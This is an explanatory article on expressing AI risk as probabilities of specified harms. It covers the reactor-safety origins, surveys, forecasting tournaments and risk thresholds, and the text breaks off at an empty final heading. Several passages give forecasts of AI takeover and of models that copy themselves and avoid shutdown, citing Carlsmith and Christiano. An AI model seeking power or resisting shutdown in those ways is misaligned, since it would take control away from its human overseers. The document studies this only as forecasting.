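# Stating AI risk as a percentage chance of a specified harm

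## What a statement of this form says, and where the form comes from

People who assess the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often state them as a percentage chance of a harm of a given size, such as a 10% chance that AI causes more than a million deaths by 2030. Forecasters publish such figures, researchers collect them from experts in surveys, and some policy scholars want companies and regulators to adopt them as limits. Nuclear engineers developed this format in the 1960s and 1970s to discuss accidents that no American commercial power reactor had yet suffered.

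### The parts of a complete statement

A forecast about epidemics uses nearly the complete format. In its memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes asking 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It also asked how their answers would change if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) reached various levels of ability. According to the abstract of the full study, which has the same title, the median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if LLMs had several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

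That statement has seven parts. A looser claim, of the sort that turns up in conversation, supplies only some of them.

| Part | The epidemic forecast | "There is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A human-caused epidemic | "Catastrophe", with no definition |
| Size of harm | More than 100,000 | Missing |
| Unit | Deaths | Missing |
| Probability | 1.5% | 10% |
| Period | One year, 2028 | Missing |
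| Cause | Human action, in a world where LLMs have the listed capabilities | AI, by some unstated route |
| Baseline | 0.3%, before adding those capabilities | Missing |

The 1.5% covers every human-caused epidemic of that size, including those that would happen without any help from an LLM. Subtracting the 0.3% baseline leaves 1.2 percentage points as an estimate of the marginal risk, meaning the increase that AI causes over the baseline. This estimate is rough because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the experts' own differences. The 1.5% is also conditional. A report that experts see a 1.5% chance of an AI-enabled epidemic in 2028 omits both the baseline and the condition, and so presents the answer to a hypothetical question as a prediction.

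Careful writers also leave out parts of the statement. The sentence in the study's abstract that gives the 0.3% baseline describes an epidemic "that causes 100,000 deaths", omitting "more than" and the year. Most readers will correctly assume "more than", but they can't infer the year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2024) gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with an AI system's instructions. The example includes the event, the cause and the increase but not the period, and "0.01%" could mean a hundredth of a percentage point or a ten-thousandth of the previous risk. It also omits the size of the harm, unless acquiring the weapon itself counts as the harm. The paper does allow severity scales that consist of dangerous events instead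 of deaths or dollars.

### Risk as likelihood combined with severity

In ordinary speech "risk" often means probability alone, as in the epidemic forecast's "annual risk" of 0.3%. The technical usage also includes severity. Koessler and her co-authors, following the standards bodies ISO and IEC, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, uses nearly the same wording, combining "the probability of an occurrence of harm" with "the severity of that harm". On either definition, the 1.5% is only the likelihood part of the risk, and the 100,000 deaths are the severity. Some recent standards on risk management also count good outcomes under "risk", but in discussions of limits the word usually refers only to harm, and benefits are considered later, when someone has to decide how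 much harm is tolerable.

The word "combination" doesn't specify how to combine the two. TU Delft's engineering textbook, in *Definition of Risk*, gives an often-used definition of risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought this misleading. Multiplication gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same score as the certainty of one death, and they considered these "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

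Their own definition starts from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what follows? Each possible course of events, or scenario, gets one line in a list, with three entries: a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole list, which they write as a set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Each line must stand for a category of events ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), and the categories must not overlap, or the same accident would count twice. Damage can also have more than one dimension, such as lives lost and property damaged.

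Critics of reactor studies objected that any such list is incomplete, since nobody can list accidents they haven't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a final line, "other", and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Some evidence is always available, because any accident that had already happened would have its own line, so nothing in the "other" category has happened yet. People can then debate the probability of unlisted accidents instead of only objecting that the list is incomplete. This helps most when the machine has run for many years without much change, because a clean record is then better evidence that such accidents are unlikely.

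To see how one can use such a list, suppose that at most one of three accidents can happen in a given year.

| What can happen | How likely | Deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small accident | 5% | 100 | 6.1% |
| Large accident | 1% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| Disaster | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row. It gives the exceedance probability, the chance that harm reaches or passes a stated size within a stated period. The chance of at least 10,000 deaths is 1.1% because both the large accident and the disaster would kill at least that many people. On its own, "a 1.1% chance of at least 10,000 deaths" gives a minimum death toll for those cases but no maximum. Kaplan and Garrick call a graph of the last two columns the risk curve.

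Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. In the example, it is 5% of 100, plus 1% of 10,000, plus 0.1% of 1,000,000, or 5 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,105 deaths a year. No year in the example has 1,105 deaths, and nearly 94 years in a hundred have none.

The same gap between the average and any actual year appears in published work on AI. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI systems that raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that also help them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing 12,000 by the extra 0.85 percentage points gives an average of roughly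 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The 12,000 therefore represents a small added chance of an epidemic that would kill more than a hundred times as many people. The report's abstract page gives different figures for much the same case (0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths, $120 billion), so anyone quoting the estimate should identify the version.

### From reactors to AI

American nuclear regulators adopted this format after first estimating the harm from an accident without a reliable estimate of its probability. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the commission called the probability "exceedingly low", about one in a million per reactor-year,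 but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Opponents of nuclear power could therefore cite the severity estimate, and there was no reliable probability to weigh against it. An attempt to estimate the probability in the mid-1960s produced widely different results. One contractor's estimate was one major accident in 500 years of operation, another estimate was as low as one in ten quadrillion, and the commission published neither.

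Until about 1966, reactor designers could argue that the containment building would hold back the radioactivity even in the worst accident. Then reviewers realised that the molten core of one of the new, larger reactors might break through it. From then on, designers had to argue that a disaster was possible but very improbable.

At a symposium in 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, presented this kind of argument as a graph. He proposed judging each possible reactor accident by how often it would occur and how much radioactive iodine-131 it would release. Griesmeyer and Okrent reproduce his limit line in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. A release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer, so that very large accidents would add less to the expected harm than small ones. According to Wellock, Farmer chose this slope because he believed that the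 public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Farmer also proposed an overall criterion of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. His line measured severity by the amount of iodine-131 released, so the number of deaths corresponding to any point on the line still depended on how many people lived nearby.

The full statement, which gives the chance of a specified number of deaths, arrived with the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study. His team traced how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to melt a reactor core, then worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. For a single plant in a single year, the study put the chance of an accident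 with 10 or more deaths at about 1 in 3 million, with 100 or more at 1 in 10 million, and with 1,000 or more at 1 in 100 million. It also estimated a chance of about 1 in a million per plant-year of a billion dollars in property damage. It then compared the results for the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980 with aircraft crashes, dam failures and hurricanes. It found that a reactor accident with 1,000 or more deaths was about as likely as a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American city.

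Those death counts covered only people who would die soon after the accident. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year might also cause some 170 cancers a year for a few decades, which the study reported in a separate table. Rasmussen's team left delayed deaths out of the headline comparison because no comparable data existed for other accidents, but a reader could easily miss the restriction. The study's unsound comparisons, gaps in data and errors of calculation drew such heavy criticism that the NRC partly rejected the report in 1979. The NRC's retrospective, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), calls the disavowal of the executive summary "a public humiliation". The study had, however, identified the kind of safety weaknesses that led to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its method remained in use, and Wellock describes the study as the founding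 document of probabilistic risk assessment.

By 2008 researchers were applying the same wording to threats to humanity as a whole, including AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll at a conference in Oxford, where participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. For deaths caused by superintelligent AI, the median answers were 10% for at least one million, 5% for at least one billion, and 5% for human extinction. These are three points on a risk curve, as in the reactor study, but they rest on opinions at one conference rather than 70 man-years of work on failure rates. Taken at face value, the two equal figures leave no probability for an AI disaster that kills at least a billion people but not everyone. That may reflect what participants believed about superintelligence, or it may only reflect a preference for round numbers.

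### What people use the form for

One use is to inform the public. The AEC officials who sponsored the reactor study also wanted to convince people that reactor accidents were very unlikely, as the NRC has acknowledged in a retrospective, and the comparison with meteorites served that purpose.

A second use is ranking risks. In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, compared many technologies by their risks and benefits and asked "How safe is safe enough?" Ranking works when one risk is more likely to cause harm of every size. But Kaplan and Garrick point out that two risk curves can cross. If one design is more prone to small accidents and the other to large ones, neither risk is simply bigger.

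The form can also help decide how much a precaution is worth. If a safer design costs more, Kaplan and Garrick would have the buyer compare the curves for both designs and ask whether the difference is worth the money, and what else the same money could do, for example on road safety. Stating expected harm in dollars makes this quicker. Taken at face value, the bioterrorism estimate of $100 billion a year means that a safeguard that removed all the added risk would be worth at most that much per year.

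Farmer had in mind using such statements to set limits, and this use has attracted the most interest in AI policy. A limit of this kind, called a risk threshold, fixes in advance how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Koessler and her co-authors sketch one for cybercrime, in which the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They left X and Y unspecified. They observed in June 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and that any thresholds companies had set were based on what a model can do. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies had promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, in wording that let them choose between model capabilities, estimates of risk and other measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry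 body, reported in its February 2025 brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that capability thresholds had become the most common kind. The forum explained that developers can measure a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk.

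## Which event, over what period, and compared with what

The same beliefs about AI can lead to percentages that differ by a factor of four, depending on how the speaker understands the question. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was often asked for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, for example. In 2023 he replied with a list of guesses, because he thought the question had many versions with different answers.

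### The event

| Event | Christiano's guess in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| AI systems take over, including ones that other AI systems build | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete. The events overlap. The 20% for most people dying consists of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He used "most" to mean more than half, so the 20% includes outcomes short of extinction. He put takeover itself at 22%, so most people survive in half of those cases. The 46% consists of that 22%, the same 9% for other deaths, and 15% for other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia.

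Christiano warned that his numbers deserved "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day and 33% the next. Noise of that size could easily explain the difference between 20% and 22%. It doesn't explain the gap between 11% and 46% well, because the 11% event is one of the ways the 46% event can happen. More recently, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That describes something close to a takeover but gives no percentage or date, so readers can't tell how far he has moved from 22%.

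AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, combines two events in one question. It asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A world where people survive but no longer control their future might count, though this would be much harder to recognise or measure than extinction. In 2023 the group gave different respondents different versions of the question, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers.

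| Stated cause of extinction or disempowerment | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None stated | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None stated | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes one way the first could come true, so it can't be more probable, yet its median was twice as high. The versions went to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Naming a specific cause may make the disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit didn't change the median. Either most respondents thought any such catastrophe would happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the period.

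Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that news headlines about the survey were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, although none of the three versions of the question asked about extinction alone. They also reduced a wide range of opinion to one number. For the first version, the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

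AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median for the version with no period had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. If most people answer in round numbers, a few respondents moving from 5% to 10% can shift the median by the same amount. Across all three versions, only 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Saying that researchers' estimate of the danger has doubled therefore overstates the change in their answers as a whole. The survey probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts sampled.

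Changing the event and the period together can almost remove a disagreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had revealed large gaps between experts and generalist forecasters. For the new project, the institute recruited 11 sceptics about AI risk and 11 people who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the groups read, debated and made forecasts. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports their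 final median forecasts.

| Event | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's figure is about 167 times the sceptics' on the first question and a third higher on the second. Both the event and the period changed, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which change mattered more, but the participants' other answers suggest that both did. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill every living human,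 which matters far more for extinction than for a large fall in population.

Eight weeks of debate hardly changed either group's answer to the first question. The concerned group lowered its estimate slightly from 25%, the sceptics raised theirs slightly from 0.10%, and many participants said the arguments had not caused their change. The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them closer, but one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap. Their agreement on the thousand-year question may mean less than it seems to, since 30% or 40% over so long a period could largely express ignorance, and many participants stressed that they had no confident predictions about distant events. The gap on the first question matters more for a government deciding what to do this decade.

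A lower bar for the size of the harm also raises the percentage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters gave the higher figure even though they had made up most of the sceptics three years earlier. A writer could accurately describe superforecasters as very worried or hardly worried about AI, depending on the event in question.

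### The period

The period a forecast covers easily changes when people repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" was greater than 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in its text, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which ends in about four years instead of ten.

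To see how much such a change matters, suppose that the event has a probability p in any year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and of getting through n years (1 − p)ⁿ. In all other cases the event happens at least once, so the cumulative risk P is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% a year, the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, it is 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or about 52%. Multiplying 1% by 74 gives 74%, which is too high. For an event that can happen more than once, such as an epidemic, 0.74 is the average number of events in 74 years, and some 74-year periods would contain two or three.

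| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 74 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 20% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 52% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 67% |

The same formula gives the yearly risk behind a cumulative one: p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). A 10% risk over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year. If "this decade" runs to the end of 2030, a 10% risk in the time left comes to about 2.4% a year, so the newspaper's summary implies more than twice the yearly risk. The conversion requires a stated period. The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without a time horizon. That would mean 6.7% a year over ten years, or 0.7% a year over a century.

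The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that the years are independent. The first assumption fails if AI systems become much more capable, or if people learn to control them. The calculation then has to multiply each year's separate chance of avoiding the harm, and very different futures can have the same total risk. A 20% risk over 74 years could mean 0.3% every year, or 2.2% a year for the first ten years and nothing afterwards. By the end of the tenth year, the cumulative risk would be 3% in the first case and 20% in the second.

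Forecasters in the adversarial collaboration did not assume a constant rate of risk. At a constant rate, the concerned group's 40% over a thousand years would imply only about 4% by 2100, but they gave 20% for that period, and for a narrower event. The Forecasting Research Institute found that this group concentrated their risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. Christiano's ten-year period begins when powerful AI exists, not on a fixed date, and he expected nearly all of the takeover risk to fall within it. Converting his figures into a risk by 2100 requires a separate forecast of when powerful AI will exist.

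The second assumption fails when the same unknown fact affects every year. Suppose it's equally likely that advanced AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe every year or no risk at all. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in the table. But over 74 years it is about 39%, rather than the formula's 52%, and it can never exceed 50%. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that AI is harmless, so the estimated risk for the next year falls. Over ten years the difference is small (9.1% against 9.6%), so the formula is much more reliable for converting a yearly figure into a ten-year one than for extending it to the end of the century.

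### How much one figure covers

Whoever sets a limit on risk must decide which harms count towards it. A limit on deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks covers only some of the possible deaths from AI. If a regulator applied the same limit separately to biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, it could permit about three times as much total risk as if it applied one limit to all three together. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, a limit with a narrower scope must be stricter.

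The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to set separate limits for three dangers that rocket launches pose to the public. These were explosive debris, the release of toxic substances and the pressure wave from an explosion. For each, the average number of casualties per launch could not exceed 30 in a million. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. The new limit is more than three times as high as each old one, but the total allowance hardly changed, because the three old limits add up to 90 in a million and 1 in 10,000 is 100 in a million.

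The change gave operators more freedom. A launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and no other danger would have broken the old rule, even though it is safer overall than a launch that just met all three old limits. The new single limit allows it. But separate limits can each be assigned to the people who understand that danger best. Koessler and her co-authors note that different government departments may hold information about different AI risks, which would make separate limits easier to check.

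The launch limits can be added up because they are averages, which add even when the dangers are related. Probabilities can be added this way only if no two of the events can happen together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and put 18 of them above a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. If each of the 18 had a chance of exactly 10% and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If any catastrophe would count under all 18 headings, the chance would be 10%. The categories seem to overlap, since a race between companies could lead to a dangerous capability and then to an attack, and the study has a separate category for each. Kaplan and Garrick's rule that categories must not overlap would prevent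 this problem, but it is hard to follow when the causes of a disaster form a chain.

A limit also needs a unit of activity. American aviation guidance allows a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year could reach that limit and have one such failure in a century, while a fleet ten times the size could have one every ten years. Nuclear limits apply per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months as a convenient period because it fits the business year, but a terrorist might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and harm that arrives after the twelve months wouldn't count. Koessler and colleagues also point out that distance matters less for AI than for a reactor. US nuclear regulators assess the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the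 risk to society within 50 miles, whereas an AI model available worldwide could contribute to harm anywhere.

The last question of scope is how directly AI must cause the harm. The usual legal test asks whether the harm would have happened but for the model. This excludes a murder by someone who used a chatbot for an unrelated purpose, but it includes an enormous number of remote consequences. Koessler and her co-authors therefore consider counting only direct effects, which would include harm to users and attacks by malicious people but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. A statement about "deaths caused by AI" could follow either rule, and the totals might differ greatly.

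### Compared with what

Some harms would happen without AI. Criminals attacked computer networks long before chatbots existed, so the total risk of a major cyberattack is a poor measure of AI's contribution. For such harms, Koessler and colleagues prefer limits on the marginal risk, the increase over a baseline. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, the baseline is close to zero, so the total and marginal risks are nearly the same. The total still matters to the people exposed to the danger, and if society is already close to the most risk it can tolerate, even a small increase may be too much.

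An increase can be absolute or relative, and Koessler and her co-authors insist on absolute increases. They observe that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A 5% rise means 50,000 more deaths a year if the cause kills a million people annually, but one more death every two years if it kills ten. A relative figure can still describe the evidence well if the baseline is given with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a trial of how much access to LLMs improves people's laboratory skills. They predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a large human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. If the baseline probability of such an outbreak were 0.3% a year, the absolute increase would be 0.3 percentage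 points.

The choice of baseline is contentious when several companies sell similar models. Suppose that one very capable model would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that a second such model would add nothing, since an attacker needs only one. If the second company includes its rival's model in the baseline, its marginal risk is zero and it can release its model under any limit. If it leaves the rival's model out, its marginal risk is 1.2 percentage points. One argument for including the rival's model is that withholding the second model would deprive people of its benefits without preventing any epidemics. But if companies also include models that they only expect their rivals to release, Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so. In the example, both companies could call their marginal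 risk zero before either had released anything, and the yearly risk would still rise to 1.5% if they then released their models.

A similar problem arises if a company compares each new model with its predecessor. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points of risk would all stay under a limit of 0.2 points, although together they add a full point. Measuring from a fixed date would show the total increase, but it would also count risks created by earlier releases against the latest one, and withdrawing the latest model might not remove those risks. Koessler and her co-authors leave the choice of baseline open but ask whoever sets a limit to define the baseline clearly.

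An estimate can compare the risk with and without safeguards. In its July 2025 study of LLM-enabled biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how much protective measures would lower the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic if LLMs had the abilities listed in the study. The measures included safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make it harder for an attacker to buy the genetic material for a pathogen.

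| World in 2028 | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| LLMs have the listed abilities | 1.5% |
| LLMs have the listed abilities, with safeguards on models and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The three medians come from the same people, and the large differences between them reflect different conditions rather than different opinions about the danger. A campaigner for regulation could quote the 1.5% and a company with good safeguards the 0.4%, and both would be quoting the study correctly. The comparison also suggests that the measures would remove most of the added risk, but the experts were judging a package that depends partly on governments and DNA suppliers, so an AI company can't claim the whole reduction for its own safeguards. The 0.4% also doesn't apply if people can freely download an equally capable model and remove its protections.

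Broader forecasts contain similar conditions, which people often omit when they repeat the number. The experts who judged 18 kinds of AI risk to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophe were considering a business-as-usual scenario. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI that the risk of extinction within three years is 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano's figures, by contrast, already allowed for efforts to prevent disaster. He thought that without any such effort, the chance of a takeover by human-built AI systems would be about 50% instead of 15%. He added that "no effort" wasn't a fully coherent scenario, since it is hard to separate regulation from what companies would do anyway.

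Citing a low estimate of AI risk as a reason against restrictions can be a mistake, because the forecaster may have counted on those restrictions. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a commenter on an essay by Hanania noted that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to restrict AI. The opposite mistake is to treat a forecast that assumes no precautions as a prediction for a world that is already taking some.

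## Where the percentage comes from and how far it can be trusted

People estimate a probability by counting past events, modelling the steps that lead to an event, or judging directly how likely an event is. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* surveys techniques of all three kinds, from fault trees to opinion polls. For AI, estimates depend more on judgement as the harm gets larger.

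### Frequencies, models and judgement

| Harm | Counting | Modelling | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of driverless cars | Crashes per mile driven | Simulated driving | Little need for it |
| AI-assisted cybercrime | Many recorded attacks, but AI's share is hard to isolate | Steps of an attack and resulting losses, with some guessed inputs | Surveys of experts |
| AI-assisted epidemic | Few biological attacks, and no large epidemic among them | Number of capable attackers, chance of success, size of epidemic | The experts' 0.3% and 1.5% a year |
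| Human extinction caused by AI | Nothing to count | Chains of steps, with a guess for each | Surveys and tournaments |

Counting past cases works best when a harm is frequent and its causes change slowly. For a rare harm, even a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose AI has caused no disaster of a certain size in ten years. A yearly risk of 26% would still produce such a record about one time in twenty, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. The record therefore rules out only very high risks, and it comes from weaker AI systems than the ones people now worry about. Extinction is even harder to estimate this way because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species*, it would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened.

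A model can help when the whole event is unprecedented but its parts are more familiar. The best-known model of an AI takeover is in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimates the risk by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build AI systems capable of advanced planning at a reasonable cost. Each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. He gave 80% that there would be strong incentives to build such systems, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, 65% that some systems would seek power in damaging ways, 40% that they would end up disempowering nearly all of humanity, and 95% that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six gives

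0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Critics of the model can say which step they reject, but each of the six numbers is still a judgement, and small errors compound. Lowering every number by 10 percentage points would give a result of 1.6%, while raising every number by 10 points (with the last one capped at 100%) would give about 13%.

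### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most elaborate attempt to collect direct judgements took place in 2022. Its designers needed a way to reward good forecasts of events that nobody could check for decades, if ever. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a method called reciprocal scoring. Organisers split skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, which is known within days and can be used to score the prediction. If the teams can't collude and each expects the other to work hard, a forecaster's best strategy is to work out what a careful forecaster would conclude, which should match their own best estimate.

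The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them in fields such as AI, biological risk and nuclear weapons. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams that exchanged arguments and wrote up the best case for higher and lower figures. The institute paid modest incentives for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the exercise as mostly asking people with good records for their honest impressions.

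| Event by 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the 6% and 1% as the figures for AI in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Members of each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction caused by AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

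Before the tournament, the organisers expected argument to bring the two groups closer together. Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its next steps, reports that on the most disputed questions, including AI extinction, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the tournament's full report, recalled hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters.

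The institute's eight-week follow-up with sceptics and concerned participants didn't produce agreement either, although Karger thought people had understood each other's arguments well. He saw evidence that the two sides differed in their general views of the world, such as how well societies cope with shocks. The tournament results were consistent with this, because people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks too.

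The sceptics said, however, that their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, so they didn't expect to change their minds.

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the 38 were about AI's performance on tests, and AI improved faster on all four than most forecasters had expected.

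| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

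The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that both experts and superforecasters greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither experts nor superforecasters, taken individually, beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. Participants whose short-run forecasts had been accurate were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

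These results make the superforecasters' record a weaker reason to prefer their 0.38%, at least for questions about AI, but they don't establish the experts' 3%. Four tests of related abilities are a small sample, and a forecaster could be wrong about mathematics scores but right that humans would keep control of AI. The superforecasters' own answers give a rough idea of how much difference faster progress might make to the risk. When they assumed that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive by 2070, their median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose to about 1%, which is still only a third of the experts' figure.

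### Percentages and odds

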